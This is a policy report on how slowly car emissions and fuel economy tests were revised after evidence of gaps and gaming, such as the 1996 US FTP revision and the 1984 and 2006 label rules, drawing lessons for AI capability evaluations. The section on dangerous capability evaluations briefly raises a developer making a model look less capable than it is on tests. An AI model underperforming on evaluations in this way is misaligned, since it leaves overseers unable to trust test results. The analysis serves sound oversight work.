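# How long vehicle tests took to be revised after evidence of gaming, and what that implies for AI evaluation

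## How cars and AI models are tested, and how a test can be gamed

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States or Europe, it must measure the car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory, under conditions that regulators fix in advance. Similar tests produce the fuel consumption figure that buyers see in the showroom, and separate programmes crash new cars and publish safety ratings. All of these tests are proxies for how the car will perform over years of ordinary use, which nobody can observe on the day of sale. Several times since the 1970s, researchers or regulators have found that official results differed from real use, or that carmakers had prepared cars for the test rather than for the road. The authorities then revised the test, but only after a delay. The revision lag is the time from the first public evidence of a problem to the first products that must pass the revised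 test.

AI developers also test their models before release, in part to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. These tests can go wrong in some of the same ways as vehicle tests. New AI models also come out far more often than carmakers redesign cars, so a delay that spans one generation of cars could span many generations of AI models. How long vehicle regulators took to revise their tests, and why, is therefore useful evidence on whether AI evaluation can keep up.

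### A laboratory emissions test

An emissions test measures how many grams of each pollutant, and of carbon dioxide (CO2), a car emits per kilometre. Before the laboratory test, engineers establish the car's road load, the force that opposes its movement at a given speed, which comes mostly from air drag and the rolling resistance of the tyres. According to a review of CO2 testing by the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism (SAM, 2016), the carmaker usually measures road load with a "coast down" on a test track, supervised by the approval authority. A driver brings the car up to speed and lets it roll, and the rate at which it slows gives the road load.

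In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels rest on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer, a machine that the US government's guide *How Vehicles Are Tested* compares to an exercise bike. Technicians set the rollers to resist the wheels as air and the road would. A trained driver then follows a test cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds over time, using a screen that shows the required speed next to the actual one. *A reference book of driving cycles* (Barlow, Latham and colleagues, 2009) catalogues 256 of these patterns for the British transport department, though most testing uses the few that appear in legislation.

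The rules leave the laboratory little freedom. Under the 1998 version of the European Union's Directive 70/220 (1970), the car had to stand in a room at 20 to 30 °C for at least six hours, and until the engine oil and coolant were within two degrees of the room's temperature. The test took place in the same temperature range, with a fan blowing air over the car. Instruments recorded the car's speed over time so that examiners could check whether the driver had followed the cycle. A hose carried exhaust from the tailpipe to a sampling system that collected gas in a bag, which the laboratory had to analyse within 20 minutes of the end of the cycle. Laboratories can also calculate fuel consumption by measuring the carbon in the exhaust, which is more accurate than reading a fuel gauge.

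All this detail is there to make the test repeatable. Emissions vary a lot from one drive to the next, which Barlow and colleagues gave as the reason for testing under standard laboratory conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the test method behind American fuel economy labels. In *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), a rule that revised the label, it argued that buyers can compare two cars fairly only if both went through the same test under the same conditions, a "common yardstick". The EPA also needed to check the figures that carmakers submit, which it can do only if a second run of the test gives the same answer as the first. Tests on public roads would introduce different drivers, traffic and weather. The European experts whom SAM consulted wanted more realistic tests but still agreed that test cycles should stay simple and reproducible.

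Making a test repeatable also makes it predictable. For two laboratories to get the same number, regulators have to publish the speed for every second, the gear, the room temperature and the state of the engine at the start. The engineers who design the car therefore know years ahead at which speeds and engine loads the emissions will count, and at which they will not. Regulators could make the test harder to prepare for by varying the speeds or the temperature from one test to the next, but the results would then be harder to compare and check.

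### The New European Driving Cycle

For many years, the EU's laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace in 2017. In the NEDC, the car drives an urban part four times without a break and a faster extra-urban part once. DieselNet's *Emission Test Cycles*, a technical reference page, gives the main figures.

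| | Urban part, one run | Extra-urban part | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 195 s | 400 s | 1,180 s |
| Time standing still | 57 s | 39 s | 267 s |
| Average speed, stops included | 18.35 km/h | 62.59 km/h | 33.35 km/h |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Strongest acceleration | 1.042 m/s² | 0.833 m/s² | 1.042 m/s² |

The test lasts just under 20 minutes, and the car stands still for more than a fifth of it. Acceleration is gentle throughout. In each urban run the car sets off three times, first to 15 km/h, then to 32 km/h and finally to 50 km/h. The official schedule allows 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill, including two gear changes. The car reaches 120 km/h near the end of the extra-urban part, but holds that speed for only 10 seconds.

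The sequence is the same in every test, and for cars with a manual gearbox it fixes the gear as well as the speed. At 61 seconds into every urban run, in every laboratory in Europe, a manual car has just reached 32 km/h in second gear. Barlow and colleagues described the NEDC as "highly stylised", with little relation to the way people drive. They compared it with a cycle that researchers built from recordings of cars in traffic, in which the speed is rarely constant.

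Regulators did make small changes to the procedure, but they kept the same pattern of speeds. The older version let the engine idle for 40 seconds before anyone collected exhaust. From 2000, according to DieselNet, sampling began when the engine started, so the first seconds of a cold start counted too.

### Legal limits, consumer labels and published ratings

Authorities put test results to three different uses, and the consequences for a carmaker differ a great deal between them.

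A car may go on sale in the EU only after a national authority certifies that its type meets the legal requirements, a process called type approval. EU legislation sets both the emission limits and the test. The limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides apply to every vehicle. SAM explained that the CO2 rules instead apply to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year, with EU-wide targets of 130 grams per kilometre for 2015 and 95 grams for 2021. A manufacturer may therefore sell cars that emit more than the target if it sells enough that emit less.

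The tests often take place on the carmaker's own premises. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016), summarising evidence given to a European Parliament inquiry, reported that the Luxembourg authority had no laboratory and relied entirely on manufacturers' facilities. The German and Dutch authorities told the inquiry that they made no checks beyond the laboratory test for approval. EU law has since allowed the Commission to review national authorities' work and to test vehicles itself (European Court of Auditors, 2019).

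In the United States, a single federal agency, the EPA, has this role. Carmakers test their own vehicles, usually pre-production prototypes, and report the results to the agency. The EPA confirms about 15% of the fuel economy results, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. Its laboratory also tests used vehicles, mostly one to seven years old, to see whether their emission controls still work, according to the EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*.

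A consumer label reports a test result without setting a pass mark. American window stickers have carried EPA fuel economy estimates since the late 1970s. EPA intended the estimates to help buyers compare cars and to give them a reasonable idea of the fuel economy they will get. A test can serve the first purpose well and the second badly. If every car uses 15% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, the estimates still rank the cars correctly but overstate the fuel economy of each one.

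European labels also show fuel consumption and CO2 figures, which come from the same type-approval test that counts towards carmakers' CO2 targets. National governments also use these figures for car taxes. One laboratory result therefore affects a carmaker's legal compliance, its customers' tax bills and its advertising, so the carmaker has several reasons to want a low number.

A published rating, such as the stars that a New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) awards after crash tests, works only through buyers' choices, because a carmaker may still sell a car with a poor rating. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA runs the programme. In Europe, it is run by Euro NCAP, which does not belong to any government or to the car industry. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support Euro NCAP, and a network of facilities, 11 of them in Europe, carries out its tests.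 Such a body can change its own test without waiting for a legislature.

### Gaps and gaming

A documented gap is published evidence that test results differ systematically from results in real use, whatever the cause. The European Union (2017) acknowledged one in the regulation that introduced the WLTP, whose preamble concedes that NEDC figures for fuel consumption and CO2 were no longer adequate and no longer reflected real-world emissions. Test gaming is narrower. It means design or test preparation that improves the measured result without a matching improvement in real use. A gap can exist without any gaming, and four quite different situations can lie behind a misleading result:

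- The test omits ordinary conditions. The American highway test that the EPA introduced in 1974 had a top speed of about 60 miles per hour and ran with the air conditioning off.
- The maker tunes the product to the test. A carmaker can run the coast down with tyres and lubricants that lower the car's resistance, and SAM judged choices of this sort the largest source of uncertainty in official CO2 values.
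- The product behaves differently when someone tests it. The Volkswagen group manipulated the emission systems of its cars in this way, and the practice came to light in September 2015, as Jereb (2019), in *Briefing Paper*, recounted for the European Court of Auditors.
- Someone falsifies the result. The laboratory runs the test correctly and the carmaker reports a different number.

Only falsification is easy to catch by running the official test again. If a carmaker invents a figure, the EPA will get a different one when it repeats the test in its own laboratory. But a car tuned to the test cycle will produce the same flattering result again, and so will a car that detects the cycle and reduces its emissions during it. Repeating the test also can't show the effect of anything the test leaves out, such as air conditioning. Repeat testing is therefore weakest against the problems that have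 mattered most in the vehicle record, and finding those requires measuring cars outside the test.

The remedies differ too. A regulator can answer a false report with a fine and a corrected figure, without changing the test. If the test omits ordinary conditions or rewards tuning, penalizing one company does not help much, and the regulator has to make a protocol revision, which is a change to the test procedure. If cars detect the test, the regulator needs to penalize the company, because the law bans the practice with some exceptions, and also revise the test, because the old one cannot expose the next offender.

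The causes are hard to separate in practice. Drivers' fuel records can show that a gap exists, but not how much of it comes from an unrealistic cycle and how much from careful preparation by the manufacturer. Evidence of a gap is usually easier to get than proof of gaming, which requires some knowledge of what the manufacturer did.

### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as assist a cyberattack. Testers give the model tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it, and record how often it succeeds. A high score suggests the model is more dangerous, so a developer gaming the test would try to make the model look less capable than it is. Developers run many of these tests themselves before release and publish the results in a "system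 card". Outside organisations sometimes take part. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists the research groups METR and Epoch AI as pre-release testers and describes their evaluations as severely short of time.

The results inform a decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic tests its Claude models under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026 it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In June 2026 it released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic explained at the launch that Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and that a less capable model answers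 some queries in its place. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Many evaluations are more routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from the end of June, reports evaluations under the same policy for a model that did not advance the company's capability frontier. In each of these cases Anthropic built the model, wrote the policy, ran tests under it and made the decision, whereas European car regulation divides those roles between legislators, national authorities and manufacturers.

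## How to measure the lag: the 1996 change to the US emissions test

To measure a revision lag, one has to choose a start date and an end date, and most cases offer several candidates for each. Six dates are enough to describe any of the vehicle cases:

- First public evidence: someone publishes evidence of a gap or of test gaming.
- Official acknowledgement: the authority in charge of the test, or the legislature above it, accepts that there may be a problem.
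- Proposal: the authority publishes a draft of the revised test.
- Adoption: the authority makes the revised test binding.
- First mandatory use: the first products must pass it.
- Full coverage: all products must pass it.

The revision lag is the time from the first public evidence of gaming to the first mandatory use of the revised test. The lead time is the part of that lag after the revision is adopted. Many revisions then have a phase-in, during which the new test applies to a growing share of products until it covers them all.

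The EPA's 1996 change to the US emissions test is unusually well documented, so it is a good case for trying out these definitions.

### A cycle from the streets of Los Angeles

The American test, the Federal Test Procedure (FTP), is built around a drive through Los Angeles. The EPA's *Final Technical Report on Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995) gives its history. In the mid-1960s, staff of California's Vehicle Pollution Laboratory recorded their commutes in an instrumented Chevrolet. By trial and error, they found a 12-mile route near the laboratory with the same mix of speeds and engine loads, and named it the LA4. In 1970, six federal drivers drove the route. The engineers discarded one recording, chose the most typical of the other five and cut it to about 7.5 miles, the average length of a trip in the city. The cycle lasts just under 23 minutes, averages 19.6 miles per hour (mph) and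 peaks at 57 mph. Carmakers have certified new cars on it since model year 1972, and the EPA still uses it as "the city test".

The engineers also changed the recording to suit their equipment, according to the EPA's own account, written 25 years later. The belt-driven dynamometers of the time could not handle a change in speed of more than 3.3 mph per second, so the engineers altered the trace wherever the real drive exceeded that rate. At that rate, a car needs 18 seconds to reach 60 mph. The discarded recording also contained high accelerations, and EPA's *Support Document to the Proposed Regulations* (1995) gives these "unrepresentatively high accelerations" as the reason for dropping it.

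Hard acceleration matters because a catalytic converter is fully effective only while the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the ratio needed for complete combustion. At that ratio, a warm converter can remove more than 98% of hydrocarbons, 99% of carbon monoxide and 90% of nitrogen oxides at the same time, according to EPA's *Review of Federal Test Procedure Modifications* (1993). Carmakers held that ratio as far as possible during the test cycle, but programmed the engine's computer to inject extra fuel under heavier loads. The extra fuel adds power and cools the engine and the converter. This "commanded enrichment" can also raise hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by a factor of 20 to 100, so a few seconds of it can outweigh many minutes of ordinary driving. EPA's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995) reported that carmakers used it in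 essentially all applications.

This was a gap in the test rather than gaming. Enrichment did nothing to improve the test result, and it had a real engineering purpose. But the test gave carmakers no reason to minimize it. Some evidence suggests they would have done so if a regulator had been measuring. Mercedes told the EPA that the German government required emission control at high speeds and loads. Petrol cars from Mercedes and Volkswagen also produced extremely low emissions on the EPA's new high-speed cycle. This evidence covers only two manufacturers, and the account of the German rules is Mercedes's own.

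### Eighteen months to review the test

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, ran ten recent cars through a series of harder accelerations than the LA4 contains. Carbon monoxide emissions rose sharply in most of them, though the results varied a lot between cars. The results implied that adding a single 16-second acceleration to the federal test could double a car's measured carbon monoxide.

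In November of that year Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The new section 206(h) gave the EPA 18 months to "review and revise as necessary" its vehicle tests to reflect actual current driving conditions, including acceleration and temperature. The EPA started a review the same month and held a public meeting on 20 December. It soon found that almost nobody had measured how Americans drive. CARB had shown that hard acceleration produced high emissions, but not how often drivers accelerated hard.

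The EPA therefore organised surveys in four cities with CARB and the carmakers' associations, using two methods. In Baltimore, Spokane and Atlanta, researchers fitted recorders to 395 privately owned vehicles and logged their speed every second, in most cases for a week or more. In Baltimore, Spokane and Los Angeles, researchers in a chase car followed other vehicles along more than 550 routes and calculated their speed using a laser rangefinder in the car's grille. The chase car avoided the problem that people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded, but it was liable to lose the most aggressive drivers. Owners of high-performance and luxury cars were less willing to carry a recorder. Both biases probably made American driving look gentler than it was.

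Even so, the drivers with recorders spent nearly 13% of their time at combinations of speed and acceleration that the LA4 does not contain. They spent 7% of their time above 60 mph, faster than the cycle ever goes. Specific power, a measure of the demand on an engine, is roughly twice the speed multiplied by the acceleration. It peaked at 192 in the test cycle and at 723 on the road.

The 18 months ran out in May 1992, while the survey teams were still collecting data. (The EPA's final rule gives the deadline as 15 March 1992, which does not match the 18 months in the statute.) The EPA's first analysis, *Federal test procedure review project* (May 1993), compared the surveys with the test cycle but did not yet estimate the effect on emissions. To do that, the agency and the carmakers had to build new cycles from the recorded drives and run cars on them, which took until early 1994. The EPA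 concluded that a properly working, fully warmed-up car emitted 2.8 grams more carbon monoxide per mile in real driving than the LA4 predicted, compared with a legal limit of 3.4 grams per mile on the existing test.

### From proposal to rule

The EPA published its proposal on 7 February 1995. It kept the old test and added new ones beside it. The final version, in EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996), has two additional cycles:

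- US06 represents aggressive driving. It lasts ten minutes, starts with a warm engine and reaches 80.3 mph.
- SC03 represents the first minutes after a restart, with the air conditioning on. The car stands for ten minutes with its engine off before the cycle begins.

The old test imitated air conditioning by adding 10% to the resistance of the rollers, which was a poor substitute. In a 1994 survey in Phoenix, on days that peaked between 90 and 100 °F, the compressor ran for 61% of driving time. The EPA also required dynamometers that could reproduce real road forces over the full range of speeds, which removed the equipment limit that had shaped the original cycle. The EPA later used both new cycles for fuel economy labels too.

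Car equipment makers objected that US06 went 15 mph over the legal speed limit and so tested infrequent and illegal behaviour. The EPA replied that Congress had asked for tests to reflect actual driving conditions, whether or not drivers were obeying the law.

The carmakers' objections had more effect because they included data. The EPA had based its proposed US06 limits largely on cars built to older emission standards. After the proposal, carmakers tested 32 vehicles built to the newer "Tier 1" standards on both the old cycle and US06, and submitted the results. They also argued that a ban on enrichment would overheat engines and converters. The EPA accepted this argument and raised the proposed carbon monoxide limit for cars on US06 from 3.4 to 9.0 grams per mile. The change was smaller than it looks, because the test cars had averaged 17.6 grams with their production settings. The EPA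 calculated that the looser limit gave up only 18% of the reduction it had originally sought on that cycle.

The carmakers proposed a combined limit for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides of 1.1 grams per mile, based on the average of all the cars and lighter trucks they had tested. The EPA found from the second-by-second records of those tests that ten of 29 vehicles were running with too little fuel for the air, which made their nitrogen oxide emissions two to four times as high as those of well-adjusted vehicles. It averaged the results for the 14 vehicles that ran with neither too little nor too much fuel, then doubled that average to allow for variation, which gave a limit of 0.58 grams. The EPA's earlier proposal had implied about 0.45 grams, so it loosened the standard after the tests, but by much less than the carmakers had asked.

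The final rule was weaker than the proposal in other ways. The EPA dropped a requirement to control emissions after an engine had been off for an hour, partly because upcoming cleaner cars would reduce the benefit. Its estimate of the overall reduction in emissions from cars and light trucks fell from 18% to 11% for carbon monoxide, from 14% to 9% for nitrogen oxides and from 8% to 2% for hydrocarbons.

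The start date also moved, from model year 1998 in the EPA's proposal to model year 2000 in the final rule, after carmakers asked for more time to build test facilities and fit the changes into their normal redesigns. The EPA was under a court order to finish by the time it published the rule on 22 October 1996, and it conceded there that the regulations were "well overdue". Congress had allowed a year and a half for the task, but the EPA took almost six years and missed the deadline by four years and five months.

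### The length of each stage

The rule applied to 40% of each manufacturer's cars and lighter trucks in model year 2000, 80% in 2001 and all of them in 2002. Light trucks rated above 6,000 pounds fully loaded followed the same steps two years later. American model years usually begin in the autumn of the previous calendar year, so the calculation below uses September 1999 as the start of model year 2000.

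| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, surveys and emission tests | November 1990 | February 1995 | 4.2 |
| Proposal to adoption | February 1995 | October 1996 | 1.7 |
| Lead time | October 1996 | September 1999 | 2.9 |
| **Revision lag** | **November 1990** | **September 1999** | **8.8** |
| Phase-in for cars and lighter trucks | September 1999 | September 2001 | 2.0 |
| Further wait for full coverage of heavier light trucks | September 2001 | September 2003 | 2.0 |

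Almost half of the lag passed before the EPA proposed anything. The end dates come from the 1996 rule, but the EPA said it intended to align the schedule with a separate low-emission programme due to start nationwide in model year 2001. A one-year delay would bring the lag to almost ten years.

These figures depend heavily on which dates count as the start and the end. Each row of the next table counts the years from a different starting event to each possible end.

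| Start | Adoption, 1996 | First mandatory use, 1999 | All cars and lighter trucks, 2001 | Heavier light trucks too, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress orders a review, November 1990 | 5.9 | **8.8** | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| EPA publishes driving surveys, May 1993 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| EPA proposes a new test, February 1995 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Measured from November 1990, the lag to full coverage is more than twice the lag to adoption. If the lag is instead measured to first mandatory use, the earliest start date makes it nearly twice as long as the latest does. By choosing different start and end dates, a critic and a defender of the EPA could both quote accurate figures that differ by a factor of seven.

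Measuring the lag from the first public evidence makes sense because the regulator has less control over that date than over the others. Official acknowledgement is a bad starting point because an agency can shorten its measured lag by refusing to admit the problem. The date of acknowledgement is also hard to determine. Congress told the EPA to revise the test only "as necessary", and in February 1993 the agency still treated the need for a revision as an open question. It wanted proof that the driving left out of the test added significantly to emissions, and that a new test would lead to better cars. On a strict view, the EPA did not acknowledge the gap until it proposed the remedy, and starting from that date would cut more than four years from the measured lag.

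November 1990 is an approximate starting date. CARB's results from that year are the earliest measurements the EPA cited for the effect of hard acceleration, but the EPA cited a state memorandum, and it is unclear when outsiders could first read it. Congress acted publicly in November, and the EPA later agreed that legislators had been worried about the difference between test results and real emissions. Any other date in 1990 would change the lag by less than a year.

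The lag is best measured to first mandatory use, the earliest date on which the revision constrains what a maker can sell. Adoption is too early. No carmaker had to change anything in October 1996, when the rule was adopted, and a regulator that adopted a test quickly but then allowed ten years of lead time would look fast. Full coverage is too late, since a small group of products can delay it for years. Strictly speaking, the 1996 rule never reached full coverage, because it exempted most diesel light trucks and vehicles that ran only on alternative fuels. But when a rule first applies to only 40% of production, the maker can start with the vehicles that are easiest to adapt, so a long phase-in needs to be reported alongside the lag.

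The lag also needs to be measured separately for each flaw, even when one law covers several. Section 206(h) mentioned temperature as well as acceleration, and the EPA dealt with cold weather much sooner. In July 1992 it adopted a carbon monoxide test at 20 °F, which took effect from model year 1994, less than three years after the amendments. Averaging the two revisions would hide that the one for acceleration took about three times as long.

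### A flaw known from the first day

The engineers who flattened the accelerations in the test cycle in 1970 knew what they were removing. The agency's method became public in May 1973, when Kruse and Huls described it at an engineering conference in *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule*. If the lag is measured from 1970, it is 26 years rather than nine.

That would be the wrong measure, because every test leaves something out. The LA4 also has no hills, and the EPA decided in 1995 that it had too little data to add them. If a known omission were enough to start the lag, the lag for hills would also have started in 1970, and the 1996 rule would not have ended it. An omission counts as a documented gap only if there is evidence that it changes the results.

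In this case the omission probably mattered less at first. The EPA pointed out in 1993 that the higher a car's emissions are on the test, the smaller the relative effect of whatever the test misses. Cars of the early 1970s had high emissions at every speed. As converters cut emissions in the driving that the test covered, the few seconds of enrichment outside it made up a growing share of the total, so the omission became serious even though the test cycle had not changed.

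However, this convention favours a regulator that does not look for evidence. The EPA acknowledged in 1993 that "qualitative evidence has existed for years" that the test lacked high acceleration rates. Earlier assessments had concluded that such driving was too rare to matter, but these were also qualitative. The agency could run cars on other cycles, and did so in 1977 in a short series of tests for its report *The effects on measured emissions of a modified FTP driving cycle*. Until 1992 it lacked a large survey of how people drove, and it commissioned one only after Congress had ordered the review.

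When a test's designers knew about the flaw, it makes sense to report two intervals. For the US city test, about 17 years passed between the public description of its design and the order to review it, and it took almost nine more before the first cars had to meet the revised version. Faster rulemaking could have shortened only the second interval, because shortening the first would have required someone to pay for the driving survey earlier.

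## Tests that leave out ordinary driving: US fuel economy labels

The city test was also the first test used for American fuel economy figures. In February 1974 the EPA published a mileage guide to 486 cars and trucks, using the city test alone. Carmakers complained that this ignored highway driving, and according to the EPA the figures understated the mileage drivers were getting by about 15%. GAO's *Consumers Need More Reliable Automobile Fuel Economy Data* (1981), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes how the EPA then developed a highway test and added its result to the labels for model year 1975. Labelling was still voluntary, so the case is only loosely comparable with later revisions. But this gap, which made cars look worse than they were, lasted less than a year after the guide came out, much less time than the gaps that made cars look better.

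### The highway test

The highway test covers 10.2 miles without a stop, starts with a warm engine and averages 48.6 mph. It never exceeds 60 mph, because the EPA designed it to represent a mix of interstate and rural driving when the national speed limit was 55. The car runs in a laboratory at about 75 °F with its air conditioning off. Acceleration stays within 3.3 mph per second, as in the city test.

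The Department of Energy disclosed the test conditions in its 1978 mileage guide, which told buyers that "highway" meant non-stop driving on rural roads at about 50 mph, in warm weather and on dry, level surfaces. But most people take the word to mean a freeway. GAO reported EPA estimates that cruising at 70 mph instead of 55 can reduce fuel economy by as much as 25%, and that a cold engine can reduce it by 15% compared with a warm one.

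### A shortfall of a fifth

The earliest dated official measurement of the gap is from February 1978. *A Comparison of Fuel Economy Results from EPA Tests and Actual In-Use Experience* (McNutt, Pirkey and colleagues, 1978) described a Department of Energy study that compared the EPA's figures with the mileage of more than 5,000 cars in use. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader soon wrote about the study in *Discounting those EPA Gas Mileage Estimates*, reporting a gap of about 20% for 1977 models and about 30% for the most economical cars. He also quoted the EPA's administrator, Douglas Costle, who agreed that the programme "has some serious problems".

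Congress ordered a study that November, and the EPA delivered it in September 1980. For model years 1976 to 1978, drivers' overall mileage was 7 to 8% below the city figure, 34% below the highway figure and 19 to 20% below the combined figure.

Most of the explanations GAO listed were conditions the tests left out, such as cold, wind, hills, high speeds and hard acceleration. But the combined gap had grown from 12% for 1975 models to 20% for 1977 models, and weather and driving habits do not change that much in two years, so some of the growth probably came from the cars or from how carmakers prepared them. GAO reported that fine-tuning a test car could raise its result by 5 to 10%, and that makers used better lubricants than their production cars had and pumped the tyres 3 to 4 pounds per square inch above normal. Makers could also exploit the weight classes, because until model year 1979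 the laboratory simulated the weight of heavier cars in steps of 500 pounds, and a car of 4,749 pounds ran as if it weighed 4,500. The EPA halved the steps for 1980, and General Motors and Ford petitioned against the change, saying it had lowered their measured averages by 0.6 mpg.

So both an unrepresentative test and some test gaming affected the label. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed, though the EPA thought that driving conditions, drivers' habits, the state of their vehicles and the differences between prototypes and production cars were together more than enough to explain the gap between labeled and on-road fuel economy.

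The EPA made one quick change. From model year 1979, it took the highway figure off the label and renamed the city figure "estimated mpg", because the city result happened to be close to what drivers got overall. Complaints to the government fell sharply. However, carmakers kept advertising the highway figure, which was still an official test result, and the Federal Trade Commission's advertising rules allowed it.

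### The 1984 rule: one deduction for every car

The EPA announced in September 1980 that it was considering a revision, proposed one in June 1983 and adopted it in April 1984. It changed how the label figures were calculated but kept both tests, mainly because it also used them for emissions and for the fuel economy standards that carmakers had to meet. Starting with model year 1985, the label showed 90% of the city result and 78% of the highway result, and the highway figure returned to the window sticker.

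The EPA's final rule, *Fuel Economy of Motor Vehicles* (1984), based these factors on more than 40,000 data points from cars in use. Ford and Chrysler thought the factors reasonable. General Motors said no adjustment was needed because its customers were already getting the mileage on the label. The EPA agreed that this was roughly true, but said it was true only because General Motors was comparing mileage from all driving with a figure from the city test. Some commenters cited a fall in complaints as a reason to do nothing, but the EPA thought the fall might only mean that drivers had become used to inaccurate numbers.

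Volkswagen raised a harder objection, that a uniform deduction would penalize its cars because their technology kept the gap small. The EPA conceded that companies could differ in their technology and in how far they exploited the flexibility in the rules. But it lacked the data to calculate a separate deduction for each technology. It also rejected a separate deduction for each company, since a carmaker with a good record could change its practices afterwards and still benefit from the smaller deduction.

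A uniform deduction has the advantage of leaving the ranking of cars on each test unchanged. *A Fuel Economy Measurement Dilemma*, an engineering paper, argued that the main value of the EPA's procedure was to provide comparable figures for all manufacturers, and that changes intended to make it more representative had made it less useful. Multiplying every result by 0.90 keeps the figures comparable. But the label will not show that a car does unusually badly in the cold, and fixing the fault will not improve the car's label. The deduction also did not change how test cars were prepared. GAO had recommended that they use ordinary tyres and lubricants, but none of the 11 amendments the EPA adopted dealt with either.

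The lead time was short because the main change was simple arithmetic. General Motors had asked for at least 12 months and American Motors for 18. The EPA required the new figures after about five months, and gave carmakers another year for six amendments that involved more work, such as a standard label format. At the request of the White House budget office, the EPA also added a range of about 15% either side of each figure, which it expected to cover about three-quarters of drivers.

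Pirkey, who had co-written the 1978 comparison, wrote in *The Fuel Economy Label* (1985) that the rule took "at least nine years of work, negotiations, and deliberations," although it was neither expensive nor controversial.

### Faster roads, same deductions

The EPA's draft of the proposal had included annual updates to the deductions, but GAO pointed out in 1981 that nobody was likely to supply the data. The Department of Energy was about to end its surveys for lack of money, General Motors had no plans for another survey, and Ford expected to stop its own. The factors of 0.90 and 0.78 stayed in place for 23 model years.

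Driving changed a great deal in that time. Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and abolished the national speed limit in 1995. By the early 2000s, surveys in California and Kansas City found that about 28% of miles were driven at more than 60 mph, a speed neither test reached. Only about 20% of American driving took place between 70 and 80 °F, the range around the laboratory's temperature.

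In June 2002, the environmental group Bluewater Network asked the EPA to revise the figures. Its *Petition for rulemaking to amend testing and calculation procedures* (2002) relied on a 1993 study by Mintz and colleagues, which found that household vehicles on the road in 1985 fell short of their tested fuel economy by 18.7% for cars and 20.1% for light trucks. The label deducted about 15% for city and highway driving combined, which was already too little.

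Other evidence was less clear. *US EPA 1998 Certification Label mpg Correlated with Consumers Union Fuel Economy* (1999) compared the labels of 114 models with a consumer organisation's tests and found that the labels overstated city mileage but understated highway mileage. The American Automobile Association's results for 2004 were above the EPA's combined figures about as often as below them. The average error was therefore harder to establish than in 1978, and the stronger argument for a revision was that the tests omitted so much ordinary driving.

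The EPA took 21 months to ask for public comments on the petition, which it did in *Petition to Amend Fuel Economy Testing and Calculation Procedures* (2004). It received more than 33,000, nearly all in favour of a revision. In 2005 the magazine Consumer Reports published its own comparison, in which the gaps were biggest in city driving, and an EPA director told the magazine that the agency was "concerned about the differences". The same year Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which required the EPA to account for higher speed limits, faster acceleration, temperature and air conditioning. The EPA published its proposal in February 2006 and the final rule that December, and the new figures became compulsory for model year 2008.

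The table uses September as the start of the model year, as for the 1996 emissions rule.

| Stage, in years | 1984 revision | 2006 revision |
|---|---|---|
| First public evidence to proposal | 5.3 | about 12.5 |
| Proposal to adoption | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Lead time | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Revision lag** | **6.6** | **about 14** |

Both start dates are debatable. GAO wrote that data available in 1975 already suggested a gap, and starting there would lengthen the first lag to about nine years. For the 2006 revision, the table counts from the 1993 study, which measured a gap larger than the deductions. Counting from the petition would give just over five years, but the table doesn't do this because the petition cited evidence that was already nine years old. Whichever of these dates is used, most of the delay came before the EPA proposed a change.

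### Five tests and a deduction

The 2006 method keeps the city and highway tests and adds three that carmakers already ran for emissions: US06 for aggressive driving, SC03 for air conditioning, and the city test repeated at 20 °F. Before proposing it, EPA compared test results for more than 400 recent vehicles. Fuel economy averaged 12% lower in the cold, 21% lower with the air conditioning on at 95 °F, and almost 30% lower in aggressive driving.

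Individual cars varied widely around those averages. Fuel economy in the cold test was about 11% lower for conventional petrol cars and about 32% lower for hybrids. A hybrid saves fuel partly by switching its engine off, but many hybrids of the time kept the engine running when the heater was on. The old label therefore overstated the fuel economy of hybrids in particular, which made it misleading for comparing cars as well as for predicting their mileage.

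Miles per gallon also makes losses look larger in economical cars. A car that drops from 35 to 30 mpg burns the same extra fuel per mile as one that drops from 15 to 14.

The new formula has separate terms for the fuel a car uses in starting and the fuel it uses while running. It weights the results of the five tests by how often Americans drive in each set of conditions. These weights matter a lot, and the EPA changed several between the proposal and the final rule:

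- It cut the weight of running fuel use at 20 °F from 0.30 to 0.18, after tests at three temperatures showed that fuel use did not change in a straight line with temperature.
- It raised the assumed length of a city trip from 3.5 to 4.1 miles, after recorders in Atlanta had logged 668,000 trips. Longer trips spread the fuel used at the start over more miles.

A laboratory still cannot reproduce every condition that reduces mileage, such as hills, wind, rough roads, snow, soft tyres, heavy loads and ethanol in the fuel, so the EPA takes a further 9.5% off every result. It had proposed 11%, but lowered the figure after new national estimates of fuel use and a correction from Honda. This part of the method is still a uniform deduction, like the one from 1984, but it has to account for much less.

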